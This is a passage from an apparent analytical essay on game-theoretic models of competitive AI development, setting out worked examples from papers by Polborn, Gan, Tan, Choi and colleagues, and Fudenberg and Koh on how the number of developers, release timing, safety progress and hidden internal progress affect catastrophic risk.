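When all developers take the same level of risk, none gains by being more careful, so a developer could only gain by taking more risk. The added danger is the same whichever developer takes it, but the better chance of winning is worth most to the developer that values winning most (the one with the highest v). If that developer has no reason to take more risk, neither do the others. Their values therefore make no difference, and persuading them to care less about winning would not make the race safer.

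Every developer dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium, because a developer that kept some would fall behind its rivals without making anyone safer. Polborn focuses on the least dangerous equilibrium, as Hirshleifer did, and notes that it is the only one that would remain if developers chose one after another.

### Two, three, five and ten developers

Suppose that N developers have the same x and one of them raises its x by 1%. Its chance of winning, if everybody survives, rises by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, each worth v/100. With two developers and α = 3, the chance rises by 0.75 points, from 50% to 50.75%.

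The same step lowers the chance of survival by ε percent, where ε is what Polborn calls the survival elasticity. A catastrophe would cost the developer 1 plus its expected share of the prize, v/N. It has no reason to take the step if

αv(N − 1)/N² ≤ ε × (1 + v/N)

Dividing both sides by the last bracket gives Polborn's condition:

α × (N − 1)v / (N(N + v)) ≤ ε

For a prize worth 0.2 times the loss from catastrophe, the left-hand side is 0.045α with two developers, 0.042α with three, 0.031α with five and 0.018α with ten, so the temptation is greatest with two.

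In Polborn's numerical example, the probability of catastrophe, P, is proportional to x, so ε = P/(1 − P). The condition then gives the lowest P that can last. With two developers and α = 3, the left-hand side is 0.136, so P is 12%. A single developer would take no risk here, because it would get the prize anyway.

| Developers | Prize 0.2: danger from the condition | Prize 0.2: danger if large jumps must not pay either | Prize 2: danger if large jumps must not pay either |
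|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 42.9% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| 5 | 8.5% | 8.8% | 40.7% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 6.4% | 31.6% |

The condition rules out gains only from small increases in x, so the third and fourth columns also account for large ones. Polborn states that the condition is necessary, not sufficient, but his example treats it as sufficient. With ten developers and a danger of 5%, a developer that doubled its x would raise the danger to 10%, but it would also raise its own chance of winning a race that everyone survives from 10% to 47%. Its expected payoff would improve from −0.031 to −0.016, so 5% is not an equilibrium. The lowest danger at which no developer would gain from a large increase is 6.4%.

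Two is still the most dangerous number of developers after this correction, but adding more reduces the danger less than the formula implies. In a contest ten times as decisive, with α = 30, the formula gives a danger of 58% with two developers and 35% with ten. If we also require that no developer can gain from a large jump, the danger with ten is about 50%, assuming that full recklessness is more dangerous than that.

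One effect of extra rivals is to make a developer more cautious, because a small advance is less likely to put it ahead of them all. Its own loss if it dies stays the same, as Polborn points out, no matter how many others die.

However, each developer's expected winnings, which a catastrophe would also destroy, shrink when another rival joins. These winnings are a minor part of what a developer stands to lose if the prize is small, but if it is large, a newcomer noticeably reduces what each existing developer would lose in a catastrophe. Three developers are worse than two once v exceeds 1, as the last column shows for v = 2. Adding a fourth makes things worse again only if v exceeds 5.

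Polborn regards a prize below 1 as the normal case. At v = 1, a developer would be willing to toss a coin between winning the prize and a catastrophe, and he thinks almost everybody would refuse. That is plausible for people who could lose their lives, but less so for a company making a commercial calculation, because it can lose no more than it is worth. In Gan's baseline, the prize is three times what a developer keeps without it, which corresponds to v = 3. At that value, under Polborn's condition, the risk is highest with three developers.

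The comparison also assumes that the newcomer doesn't value winning more than every developer already in the race. If two developers have v = 0.2 and a third joins with v above about 0.22, the danger rises instead of falling. Varian's point about large groups is the same, except that it concerns the cost of effort rather than the value of winning. A newcomer that has raised money by promising to overtake everyone may well value winning the most.

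Decisiveness matters more than the number of developers in most of these cases. If full recklessness carries a 50% danger, then with two developers and a prize of only 0.2, no safer equilibrium exists once α exceeds 22. At α = 22, a 10% higher x multiplies a developer's odds by about eight. Polborn notes that if raising x costs money as well as adding danger, this extreme result need not hold, and developers that care much less about winning may choose a lower x than the rest.

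### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

Polborn also co-wrote a later working paper that argues against having many competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. This account relies on the paper's abstract and the authors' comments in a Harris School of Public Policy announcement (2026), which give the mechanism and main results but not the formulas.

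Putting resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The industry as a whole therefore goes faster, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. The paper also identifies a critical number of firms above which a firm's expected payoff from reaching AGI changes from positive to negative, though the firms still race.

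A highly simplified example with made-up numbers produces both effects. N developers split a fixed pool of resources equally, and each puts a fraction s of its resources into speed. A developer's odds of winning are proportional to the square of its s. If it wins, its AI causes a catastrophe with probability s, so only the winner's safety affects the risk. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, and a catastrophe is worth −3 to everyone.

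A developer that shifts a little more into speed gains chances of winning, at a rate of 2(N − 1)/(N²s), each worth the 1 − s probability that the win is safe. It also makes its own AI more dangerous. That matters only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/N, and a catastrophe would then leave it 4 worse off than a safe win. The two sides balance when

2(N − 1)(1 − s)/(N²s) = 4/N, which gives s = (N − 1)/(3N − 1)

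| Developers | Share put into speed, and chance of catastrophe | Expected value of AGI to whoever reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 |

The critical number is three in this example. With five developers, even the winner has a negative expected payoff, and each developer's expected payoff before the race is decided is about −0.71. If one developer put nothing into speed while the others carried on as before, its expected payoff would fall to −0.86, because it would face the same danger from the others' systems with no chance of winning the prize. In the announcement, Dziuda gives the same explanation for why firms race despite a negative expected payoff. They suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they take part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

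*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also finds that competition can push firms to invest and deploy even when doing so has negative expected value, and calls such conditions a "suicide region". According to Bueno de Mesquita, this kind of incentive can also help explain why company leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology they warn about. An industry-wide rule would ease the pressure they put on each other, so such a request need not be purely public-spirited.

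The small example shows why adding developers can either encourage or discourage shortcuts. Where only the winner's safety counts, a developer's shortcuts hurt it only if it wins. With ten developers that is unlikely, so each expects little harm to itself from taking them. In Polborn's earlier model, a developer that goes above the common level endangers itself whether it wins or loses. As rivals join, its gain from speed shrinks, but most of the added danger remains.

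The fixed pool is a strong assumption. It fits a newcomer that hires researchers away from existing developers or buys chips they would otherwise have bought, but a newcomer that brings additional money and hardware enlarges the pool. In the paper, the effect of resources per firm on the danger itself changes sign at the critical number of firms, which matters for policies that tax or cap compute.

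### More developers in Gan's model

Gan instead assumes that each added developer has its own full supply of compute, and that the prize, the decisiveness and the value each developer keeps without winning stay the same. Under his racing condition, adding developers raises the threshold for accepting a month's delay.

| Developers | Hurdle per month of delay | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
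|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A fifth developer changes nothing further, because research is already at its 95% limit. The increase from 11% to 50% shortens the takeoff period only from about 28 months to 18.

These figures depend on Gan's assumption that developers moving at a given speed create the same total danger however many there are. Two developers each contribute half of it, and four each contribute a quarter. Adding a developer therefore increases the danger only by making each one responsible for a smaller share, and so more willing to hurry. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the effect on incentives, not to estimate what a real extra developer would do.

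He also works out the alternative, in which each developer brings a fixed hazard of its own, equal to what one of three contributes in the baseline. The hurdle is then

V = 3r + 3κ × (N − 1)/N × Π/(Π + NB)

where r is the discount rate, κ the decisiveness, Π the prize and B what each developer keeps without it. With the baseline numbers, the hurdle is 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. More developers no longer always means faster ones. Each still bears the same harm from its own speed, but the chance of capturing the prize eventually thins out.

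The part of this formula that depends on the number of developers is the same as in Polborn's condition, with v equal to Π/B. The two models use different rules for combining risk and different forms of contest. But if the danger from a developer's own choice doesn't depend on how many rivals it has, the number of developers affects the incentive the prize creates in the same way in both models. Much of their apparent disagreement therefore arises because Gan divides a fixed danger among more developers and uses a larger prize.

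The two models still differ on the total danger. Under Polborn's rule, a fourth developer at the same level adds no danger, while in Gan's alternative it increases the hazard by a third. If all four kept the speed that three developers would choose, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75% to about 84%. They would in fact go slightly slower, but in Gan's calculations for one to five developers, each added developer still raises the total danger. He presents this as a numerical result for his chosen inputs, not a general law.

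### Which rule fits which danger

Deliberate misuse comes closest to the weakest-link case. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable system that will provide it, so everyone's protection depends largely on the developer with the loosest safeguards. The match is not exact, because several lax systems offer more opportunities than one. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, describes intermediate rules that rank contributions from smallest to largest and assign a weight to each rank. A rule that gives most weight to the least careful developer and some to the next is probably more realistic than either extreme.

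The risks of accidents with separate causes add up. If one company misjudges a test and another has a fault in its training process, each mistake adds a chance of disaster, and a new developer adds its own risk. Harm from the scale of deployment also adds up across developers. Polborn suggests that the catastrophe in his model could also represent AI replacing most traditional jobs very quickly, but his rule fits that case poorly, because job losses depend on how much AI all the developers sell in total, not on which of them restricts its systems least.

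If the danger of losing control over AI begins at some level of capability that nobody has yet reached, it is reasonable to judge the risk by the most advanced system. A developer that is behind then adds to the risk mainly by putting pressure on the leader. But a follower that knows less about safety also adds risk directly, because it may have an accident on reaching a dangerous level that the leader passed without one.

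The rule that only the winner's safety counts holds only if the first success ends the race, which could happen if the first developer gained enough power to stop all the others. If rivals could catch up within months, they would have their own systems, built with their own safety shortcuts, and the winner's care would protect the world only while its lead lasted.

More developers could also reduce the risk. *The Polarity Problem* argues that humanity might survive a world of many superintelligent systems, even if some were hostile, as long as a critical mass were aligned with human aims. In that case, another careful developer could add protection. The essay also warns that such a world could bring long wars between AI systems, with people as the casualties, even if many of the systems were aligned.

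Finally, developers hardly share the risk of many failures. If an AI product gives bad advice or deletes a customer's files, its developer loses business to rivals, so competition pushes towards safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, partly because this work is hard to separate from making a better product. But it argues that companies neglect the forward-looking research needed to address rare catastrophes, and it cites reports of leading developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Those reports are consistent with the racing models, but they cannot show whether another competitor would make the neglect worse.

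## When to release under a shared danger

In the models so far, developers choose how fast to go or how careful to be. Choosing when to release is different because a release can be final. A developer cannot undo it once outsiders have copied the AI model or the model has caused a disaster.

### The value of waiting

A firm has a reason to delay an irreversible decision, because it can act later with more knowledge but cannot undo a mistake. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which the finance scholar David Tan first posted in December 2025, assumes that the chance of a safe release grows with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly.

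Suppose a system is worth 100 to its developer if it is safe and costs 10 to release, and a catastrophe would cost the developer 200. The chance that the system is safe is 60% today. Each year of testing cuts the remaining risk to a quarter, so the chance rises to 90% in a year. If delay costs nothing, a developer without rivals compares

release today: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 − 10 = −30

release in a year: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 60

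It waits. A rival changes the comparison, because a developer that waits may find that the other has already released.

### Leading and following

Tan's game has two developers and ends when one of them releases. That developer is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of a safe system, π the chance that it is safe, S the follower's share of the value, I the cost of releasing, and D the loss each developer would suffer in a catastrophe. Tan expects S to be close to zero because he assumes that the first AGI would give its owner dominance in every field. With S = 0 and the numbers above, the leader gets −30 and the follower −80.

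A developer is indifferent between leading and following when the two payoffs are equal. The term (1 − π)D appears in both, so it drops out and leaves

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

In the example, this threshold is about 17. If the system is worth more than that, leading is better than following, whether the loss from a catastrophe would be 200 or two million. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

The leader's own payoff is positive only above a second threshold, which does depend on D:

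V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

This comes to 150. In Tan's "suicide region", between 17 and 150, developers release at an expected loss. If each developer lost 300 instead of 200 in a catastrophe, the upper threshold would rise to about 217 and the lower one would not change, so a worse catastrophe widens the region. To maximize their joint payoff, the developers should release only if the system is worth more than 283, because together they lose 2D in a catastrophe.

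The paper has two algebra mistakes. The printed condition for the region's existence does not follow from the two thresholds, and a sign is wrong in the derivation showing that the region widens. Neither mistake changes the conclusion. With S = 0, the region exists whenever a catastrophe is possible and would cause a loss.

### Whether the rival would release anyway

Whether a developer leads or follows, somebody releases now. If the rival would also wait, a developer that holds back avoids today's danger altogether, and D counts in full. Tan gives no payoff for the case where neither releases.

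Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence shows how much depends on this. A country that does not strike first survives, so he calculates the threshold for striking as (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which rises with the cost of war. This is the upper threshold above with S = 0. The two situations differ only in what each side expects to happen if it holds back. In his defence, Tan argues that the AI race is already under way, so a rival will accelerate by default. He contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if the cost of catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first.

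Adding a second release date to the example brings the default into the calculation. Each developer can release today or in a year. If both pick the same date, each has an even chance of being first, and the one that is second cancels its release. The table gives one developer's payoff.

| | Rival releases today | Rival waits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Release today | −55 | −30 |
| Wait a year | −80 | 20 |

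Each developer does best by matching the other, so this is a coordination game. A developer releases today only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Doubling the harm from a catastrophe raises that threshold to about 81%, so the danger deters release.

If the system is worth more than about 433, the order in the right-hand column reverses. Releasing today is then better even if the rival waits, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Halving the loss from a catastrophe lowers this threshold to about 233.

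At a prize of 100, waiting is possible only because the two release dates are a year apart. Suppose the developers can also release after six months, when the system is 80% safe. A developer that expects its rival to wait the full year then gets 30 by releasing at six months, compared with 20 by waiting. Both reason this way, so both release at six months and each get −5. Adding more dates brings the release forward again.

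| Time between possible release dates | Longest wait in equilibrium | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 months | 10% | 20 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 20% | −5 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 28% | −26 |
| 1 month | none | 40% | −55 |

The last row is close to Tan's result. Releasing a month before the rival reduces safety only slightly and wins the whole prize, so neither developer can keep waiting. With monthly dates, doubling the harm from a catastrophe doesn't change the release date, and even a tenfold increase delays it by only eight months. As the time between dates shrinks to zero, D drops out completely. The cancellation is therefore a good approximation if the follower gets nothing and a developer can bring its release forward before the rival can react, but a poor one if release takes months of visible preparation.

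It also fails if a developer that holds back keeps a valuable business. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each decide when to stop developing permanently. The danger comes from advancing the leading firm's technology, and a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built. When the risk is low, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does, but when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if its rival stops and to continue otherwise.

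If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the percentage gain in profits from one more step, with the rival's technology held fixed, no longer exceeds the added chance of disaster. For example, a step that adds 2% to profits and a 3% chance of disaster is not worth taking. A firm that stops at this point knows that its rival will see it and stop too. Greater danger moves this point earlier, which is the opposite of Tan's result. Danger also deters firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where they can change their pace at any time.

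Some company leaders describe their position as the high-risk case. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A company gives up nothing when its leader says this, so the statements are weak evidence of what either man would do.

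### When the danger depends on who releases

The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same whoever leads. Suppose a developer believes that its own system is 60% safe and its rival's only 50%. Leading still gives it −30, but following now gives −100, which widens the gap from 50 to 70. The extra 20 is D times the difference in safety. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it increases with the severity of the catastrophe. Here it exceeds the cost of releasing, so the developer would rather go first even if its system earned it nothing.

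Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, though at most one is right. Tan reads public statements by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning. The statements may well be sincere, but they also suit companies that expect to profit from leading.

The effect reverses for a developer that thinks its rival is safer. If it gives the rival's system a 70% chance of being safe and its own 60%, it prefers to follow when its loss from a catastrophe would exceed 500. A penalty that only the releasing developer pays doesn't cancel out either, which is why Tan proposes private liability.

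The danger also changes if the follower releases its own system. If two systems each have a 60% chance of being safe and fail independently, both are safe only 36% of the time. A developer that stays out then cuts the chance of catastrophe from 64% to 40%, which is worth 48 to it in the example.

Being behind can also change how much risk a competitor accepts. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its shared risks. If the rivalry is moderate, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state uses a risky technology only if it catches up. If the rivalry is intense and the state is close behind, it cuts corners for a chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. The paper also finds that making the riskiest technologies safer can help little or even backfire while nobody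 is deploying them, because competitors become more willing to use them.

### Whether a smaller disaster would deter

Tan predicts that a serious but survivable AI accident, a "warning shot", would not make developers more cautious, although many people expect it to. Such an accident might convince developers that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but the harm from a catastrophe, D, cancels out of their decision about when to release. The accident could even speed up the race if each developer believes itself to be the safer one. He allows an exception for a disaster bad enough to bring about new rules on liability or on sharing the prize.

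This prediction holds only to the extent that the cancellation does. In the example with two dates a year apart, a higher D meant that a developer would release only if it was more certain that its rival would too. A public accident could also change what developers expect of each other, since each knows that the others have seen it.

Developers may also learn from an accident that their systems are less safe than they believed. The chance that a system is safe, π, does not cancel out of Tan's formula for the lower threshold, because an unsafe system wins no prize. But the effect is weak in a winner-takes-all race. With a prize of 100 and a release cost of 10, π would have to fall from 60% to below 10% before following became better than leading. Tan's pessimism is therefore most convincing when developers are already sure that a rival is about to release and learn from the accident only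 how bad a catastrophe would be.

### Learning from a rival's release

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms, where one firm's failure can keep the other out of the market. Each firm can release its system in a first period or wait for a second. A first-period release shows whether the system is safe, and if it is not, the firm withdraws it and the harm ends. A firm that waits runs a private test, which never raises a false alarm but may miss a fault. Each firm pays only for harm that its own system causes, and only up to its liability. The model therefore leaves out the shared catastrophe at the centre of Tan's model, and a rival's accident affects a firm only by giving it information and reducing competition.

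In one example, a single firm has a system with a 60% chance of being unsafe. The system earns a profit of 1 per period if it is safe and incurs a liability of 0.85 if it is not. If the firm releases at once, it expects to lose 0.11 in the first period and gain 0.40 in the second, because it continues only if the system has proved safe. The total is 0.29. Waiting is worth 0.40 with a perfect test but only 0.145 with a test that catches half of all unsafe systems. The firm waits if the test catches at least 78% of them. The case for learning by releasing depends on the firm being able to withdraw the system. If the harm continued into the second period, an immediate release would be worth −0.22.

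If there are two firms and both have perfect tests, they learn nothing extra from an early release, so together they would do best to wait. But a firm that releases alone in the first period keeps 80% of the market, instead of half, if both systems turn out to be safe. It gets this gain of 0.3 only if both are safe, since a firm with the only safe system gets the whole second-period market anyway.

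| How similar the systems' risks are | Chance both are safe | Expected gain from going first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16% | 0.048 | Both wait |
| Halfway | 28% | 0.084 | Both wait or both release |
| Identical | 40% | 0.120 | Both release |

Similar systems make premature release more likely because a firm with a safe system is then more likely to face a safe rival, against which a head start is worth most. A firm that releases alone expects to lose 0.11 in the first period, so it releases only if it expects to gain more than that. If its rival releases too, they split the market and the expected loss, so a gain above 0.055 is enough. In the middle row, each firm therefore releases only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out.

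Firms can also wait too long to release when tests are imperfect and going first brings little advantage. Suppose two firms have identical systems, the test catches 85% of faults, and the first mover keeps only 55% of the market. If neither releases early, each expects a profit of about 0.129. If one does, its expected profit falls to 0.110, while its rival's rises to 0.180 because the rival can copy a success or avoid a failure. Neither firm therefore wants to go first, even though their combined profit would rise from 0.258 to 0.290 if one did. Firms can hold back even when their systems have nothing in common, because a rival that releases early may fail and leave them the whole market.

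Whether firms release too soon or hold back too long depends on the risk and on the advantage of going first. Choi and colleagues analyze the case where liability equals profit, both periods count equally and a system is more likely than not to be unsafe. As the risk rises, firms shift from releasing too soon to holding back too long. Above a risk of about 73%, no firm releases early, whether they compete or coordinate. Below a risk of two-thirds, a larger first-mover advantage shifts firms from holding back too long to releasing too soon. Greater similarity generally makes either problem more likely.

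The size of the advantage in AI is uncertain. Choi and colleagues say it can come from user data that improves a model, from a company using its best models in its own research, and from customers' difficulty in switching. They also cite research finding that user data can bring little benefit if rivals can get the same data or if learning soon levels off.

Holding back is a distortion only if the goal is to maximize the firms' combined profit. Choi and colleagues find that if an unsafe system would do very large harm to the public and both periods count equally, society does best when neither firm releases early. In that case, a firm that waits to learn from its rival's release may be benefiting the public, and persuading both to release early would be a mistake.

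## Restraint without an agreement, and the effect of hidden progress

A developer often cannot undo a release, but it can change its speed of development at any time, and its rivals can respond. If it slows down and they do not, it can speed up again, and if it speeds up, they may do the same. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask whether these possible responses are enough to make profit-maximising developers hold back without a contract or a regulator. The paper dates from September 2026, the same month Dario Amodei called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up.

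### A safety threshold that rises on its own

Each of the two developers sets its speed, from zero to one, at every moment. Capability is the sum of past speed, so a year at full speed adds one unit. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and institutions. It rises by g units a year whatever the developers do, where g, the speed of safety, is less than one.

Disaster is possible only when the more advanced developer is above the threshold. The hazard rate stays the same or rises as that developer moves further above it. After a pause, the danger continues until safety catches up, because the existing system is still above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits, which is the only loss they consider. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if developers also cared about harm to society.

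Until then, a developer's profit is proportional to

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

A developer's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. As a made-up example, take α = 0.10, β = 0.05 and g = 0.4. If pacing means moving at the speed of the safety threshold, a developer's profit grows each year by about:

| | Rival races | Rival paces |
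|---|---|---|
| Developer races | 5% | 8% |
| Developer paces | −1% | 2% |

Without any danger, both would do better by racing together than by pacing together. The case for restraint rests entirely on the hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a developer goes at full speed in every situation. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on where it stands:

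- If it is behind, it races until it catches up.
- If it is ahead, it may race for a while, but then it holds back until its rival or the safety threshold catches up. If safety is too far behind or its lead is too large, it keeps racing.
- If the two are level, they race up to the threshold and then move along it. If they are somewhat above it they pause, and if they are far above it they race.

A pair of strategies is a Markov perfect equilibrium if each developer's choice depends only on the current position (the two capabilities and the threshold) and if, from every possible position, neither developer could do better by switching to another strategy. This includes positions that the strategies would never lead to.

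### What racing and pacing are worth

Suppose the developers start level and exactly on the threshold. If they pace, they face no danger and their profits grow by 2% a year. At a discount rate of 0.10, future profits are worth

1/(0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5

times current annual profit. If both race, their profits grow by 5% a year, but they receive a future profit only if no disaster has happened by then. The hazard rate λ therefore works like extra discounting, and the value is

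1/(0.10 − 0.05 + λ)

The two values are equal at λ = 0.03 because racing adds three percentage points of growth a year, which exactly offsets a hazard of 3% a year.

This calculation assumes the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. For a hazard that rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, the constant rate that would give joint racing from the threshold the same value as the rising hazard does.

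| Effective hazard per year | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 12.5 | Racing |
| 3% | 12.5 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 4.5% | 10.5 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 6% | 9.1 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 8% | 7.7 | 12.5 | Pacing |

The last column follows from two cutoffs in the paper's main theorem. Pacing is an equilibrium if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is 3% here. Racing is an equilibrium if the effective hazard is at most (1 − g)α, which is 6%.

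The cutoffs differ because a developer loses more profit growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A developer that drops from full speed to 0.4 gives up 0.6 × 10%, or six percentage points of profit growth a year. If its rival slows down too, it regains three of those points because the rival takes fewer of its customers. A hazard between 3% and 6% is therefore high enough to justify a joint slowdown but not a solitary one.

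If racing carries an annual disaster risk below 3%, the developers have no coordination problem, because both prefer racing to mutual restraint. At 2% a year, racing brings an 18% chance of disaster within ten years and near-certain disaster in the long run, but the developers discount the future enough to value the faster growth more. At these risk levels, only harm to outsiders, which the model omits, could justify a slower pace.

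Above 6%, a leader on the threshold would rather pace for a while than race, even if its rival never slows down. Racing is then no longer a Markov perfect equilibrium, but it remains a Nash equilibrium for developers that start level, because if one is certain to race, the other cannot make the world safer by slowing down. However, the racing developer would be committed to a plan that it would abandon if it took the lead alone.

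This gives a developer some protection, because it can pause and let its rival take the lead, and the rival then has a reason to be careful because its own profits are at stake. When g is above one half and the discount rate is above α, Fudenberg and Koh use this argument to derive an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date. The limit applies to every equilibrium in which developers would carry out their threats, including those where choices depend on past behaviour.

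### How the prospect of a race deters a deviation

Take a hazard of 4.5%, where both strategies are equilibria, and suppose that both developers are pacing on the threshold. Each expects a value of 12.5. If one of them switched to full speed and its rival never responded, its profits would grow by 8% a year and it would get

1/(0.10 − 0.08 + 0.045) = 15.4

Pacing could not last. But if the rival also switches to full speed at once and never slows down again, the deviating developer gets only 10.5, the value of joint racing, which is about 16% less than it would get by continuing to pace.

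Game theorists call this response a grim trigger. Each developer cooperates until anyone departs from the agreed path, then never cooperates again. The threat is credible here because racing is a best response to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under this condition, threats can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both developers prefer it to joint racing. The developers need no contract, but each must expect the other to respond to a departure.

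The pacing strategy uses a milder response that does not require developers to remember the past. If one developer gets ahead, the other races until it catches up, and both then pause until safety reaches their level. A developer that breaks away knows its lead will last only as long as it keeps racing.

A leader may even give up its lead. In the example, a leader on the threshold with a lead of less than about 4.7 years of full-speed development prefers to move along the threshold and let its rival catch up, because this leads to lasting joint pacing. With a larger lead, it would have to wait too long for that benefit, so it races forever. At a hazard of 6% or more, it lets the rival catch up however large its lead is.

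This works only if the follower hurries. If it slowed down out of caution, the two could only start pacing together later, and the leader would have less reason to wait. So two developers moving at different speeds may still be on their way to a joint slowdown.

Restraint requires developers to give up more once they have passed the threshold. At a constant hazard of 4.5%, two equally advanced developers pause only if safety can catch up within about three years. At full speed they move 0.6 units a year further above the threshold, and during a pause they move back 0.4 units a year. After about two years of racing past the threshold, returning would take about three years, so beyond that point they no longer pause. At a hazard of 8%, they would pause for up to six and a half years.

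Developers can also cooperate in ways that are not safe. If α is larger than the discount rate and the hazard combined, both developers do better in an equilibrium where they take turns racing, each waiting while the other advances, than they do by pacing. Their profits grow faster, but they accept some danger in exchange.

### Why faster safety progress may not end the race

Faster safety progress favours pacing because a developer on the threshold can move faster and so gives up less growth. This lowers both cutoffs. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 4.5%, raising g from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs from 3% and 6% to 2% and 4%. Racing, previously one of two equilibria, is then no longer an equilibrium.

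That conclusion depends on the hazard being constant. If the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because racing developers move away from it more slowly. The effective hazard and the cutoffs both fall, but the hazard falls more slowly.

If each unit of distance adds 0.4 percentage points to the annual hazard and the other numbers stay the same, racing is the only equilibrium at g = 0.4, because pacing is an equilibrium only if each unit adds at least about 0.51 points. As g approaches one, that threshold falls to 0.25 points, so pacing becomes an equilibrium too. But racing remains an equilibrium as long as each unit adds no more than about 0.5 points. Safety research that almost keeps up with full-speed development therefore makes mutual restraint possible but doesn't rule out racing.

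Safety progress can rule out the racing equilibrium if the hazard rises more steeply with distance. If each unit of distance adds one percentage point to the hazard, racing and pacing are both equilibria at g = 0.4, but only pacing is an equilibrium when g is close to one. The claim that safety progress leaves the racing equilibrium in place therefore holds for gradual dangers that grow slowly with distance.

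Patience also helps when the hazard rises with distance, because the danger is greatest late in a race and a patient developer gives more weight to late profits.

The model may make restraint easier than it is in practice, because safety improves without effort from the developers and both know exactly where the threshold is. If they disagreed about the threshold, one could think it was pacing while the other thought it was racing, and the trigger could start a race by mistake. The model also assumes that safety research advances equally fast during a pause. If some of that research needs more capable systems, a pause would improve safety less than it does in the model.

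### Progress that rivals cannot see

A developer sometimes has a better model than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, L, between building a system and deploying it. Until deployment, the new capability is invisible to the rival, earns nothing and poses no danger.

A developer that breaks away from pacing now has L years before its rival can notice. In the example, it builds an extra lead of 0.6 units for every year of the lag. When its rival finally responds by racing, the lead stops growing but does not disappear, because neither can go faster than full speed. With a hazard of 4.5%, the value of deviating is

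15.4 − 4.9 × exp(−0.065L)

This equals 10.5 with no lag and approaches 15.4 as the lag grows. It exceeds the 12.5 from pacing once the lag is longer than about eight years.

| Constant hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | None |
| 3.1% | 5 months |
| 3.5% | 2.2 years |
| 4.5% | 8 years |
| 5.5% | 20 years |
| 6% or more | Any length |

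If the hazard is 6% or higher, deviating is unprofitable even if the rival never finds out. Transparency therefore matters most when the developers only slightly prefer pacing to racing, because even a few months of secrecy can then make deviating profitable.

The lags last years because the example assumes slow growth rates. If the discount rate, α, β and the hazard were all ten times as high, each lag would be a tenth as long, so an eight-year lag would last about ten months. The shorter lag is more realistic for an industry whose profits can multiply within a year.

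Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. They suggest doing this through an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation that follows a developer's internal research, such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A developer would accept such an evaluator out of self-interest if its rival accepted one too, because each could then trust the other's restraint for longer.

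However, an evaluator cannot make developers choose restraint. In the model with a lag, joint racing is a Nash equilibrium at every hazard and lag, so if both developers already expect a race, better information about each other only confirms that expectation.

The assumption that an undeployed system is harmless is also doubtful. A developer can use a strong internal model for its own research, which may cause an accident or speed up further progress. Part of the danger then begins before rivals see anything, so an evaluator could warn them about the hazard as well as deter a deviation.

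### Waiting for proof that a rival has stopped

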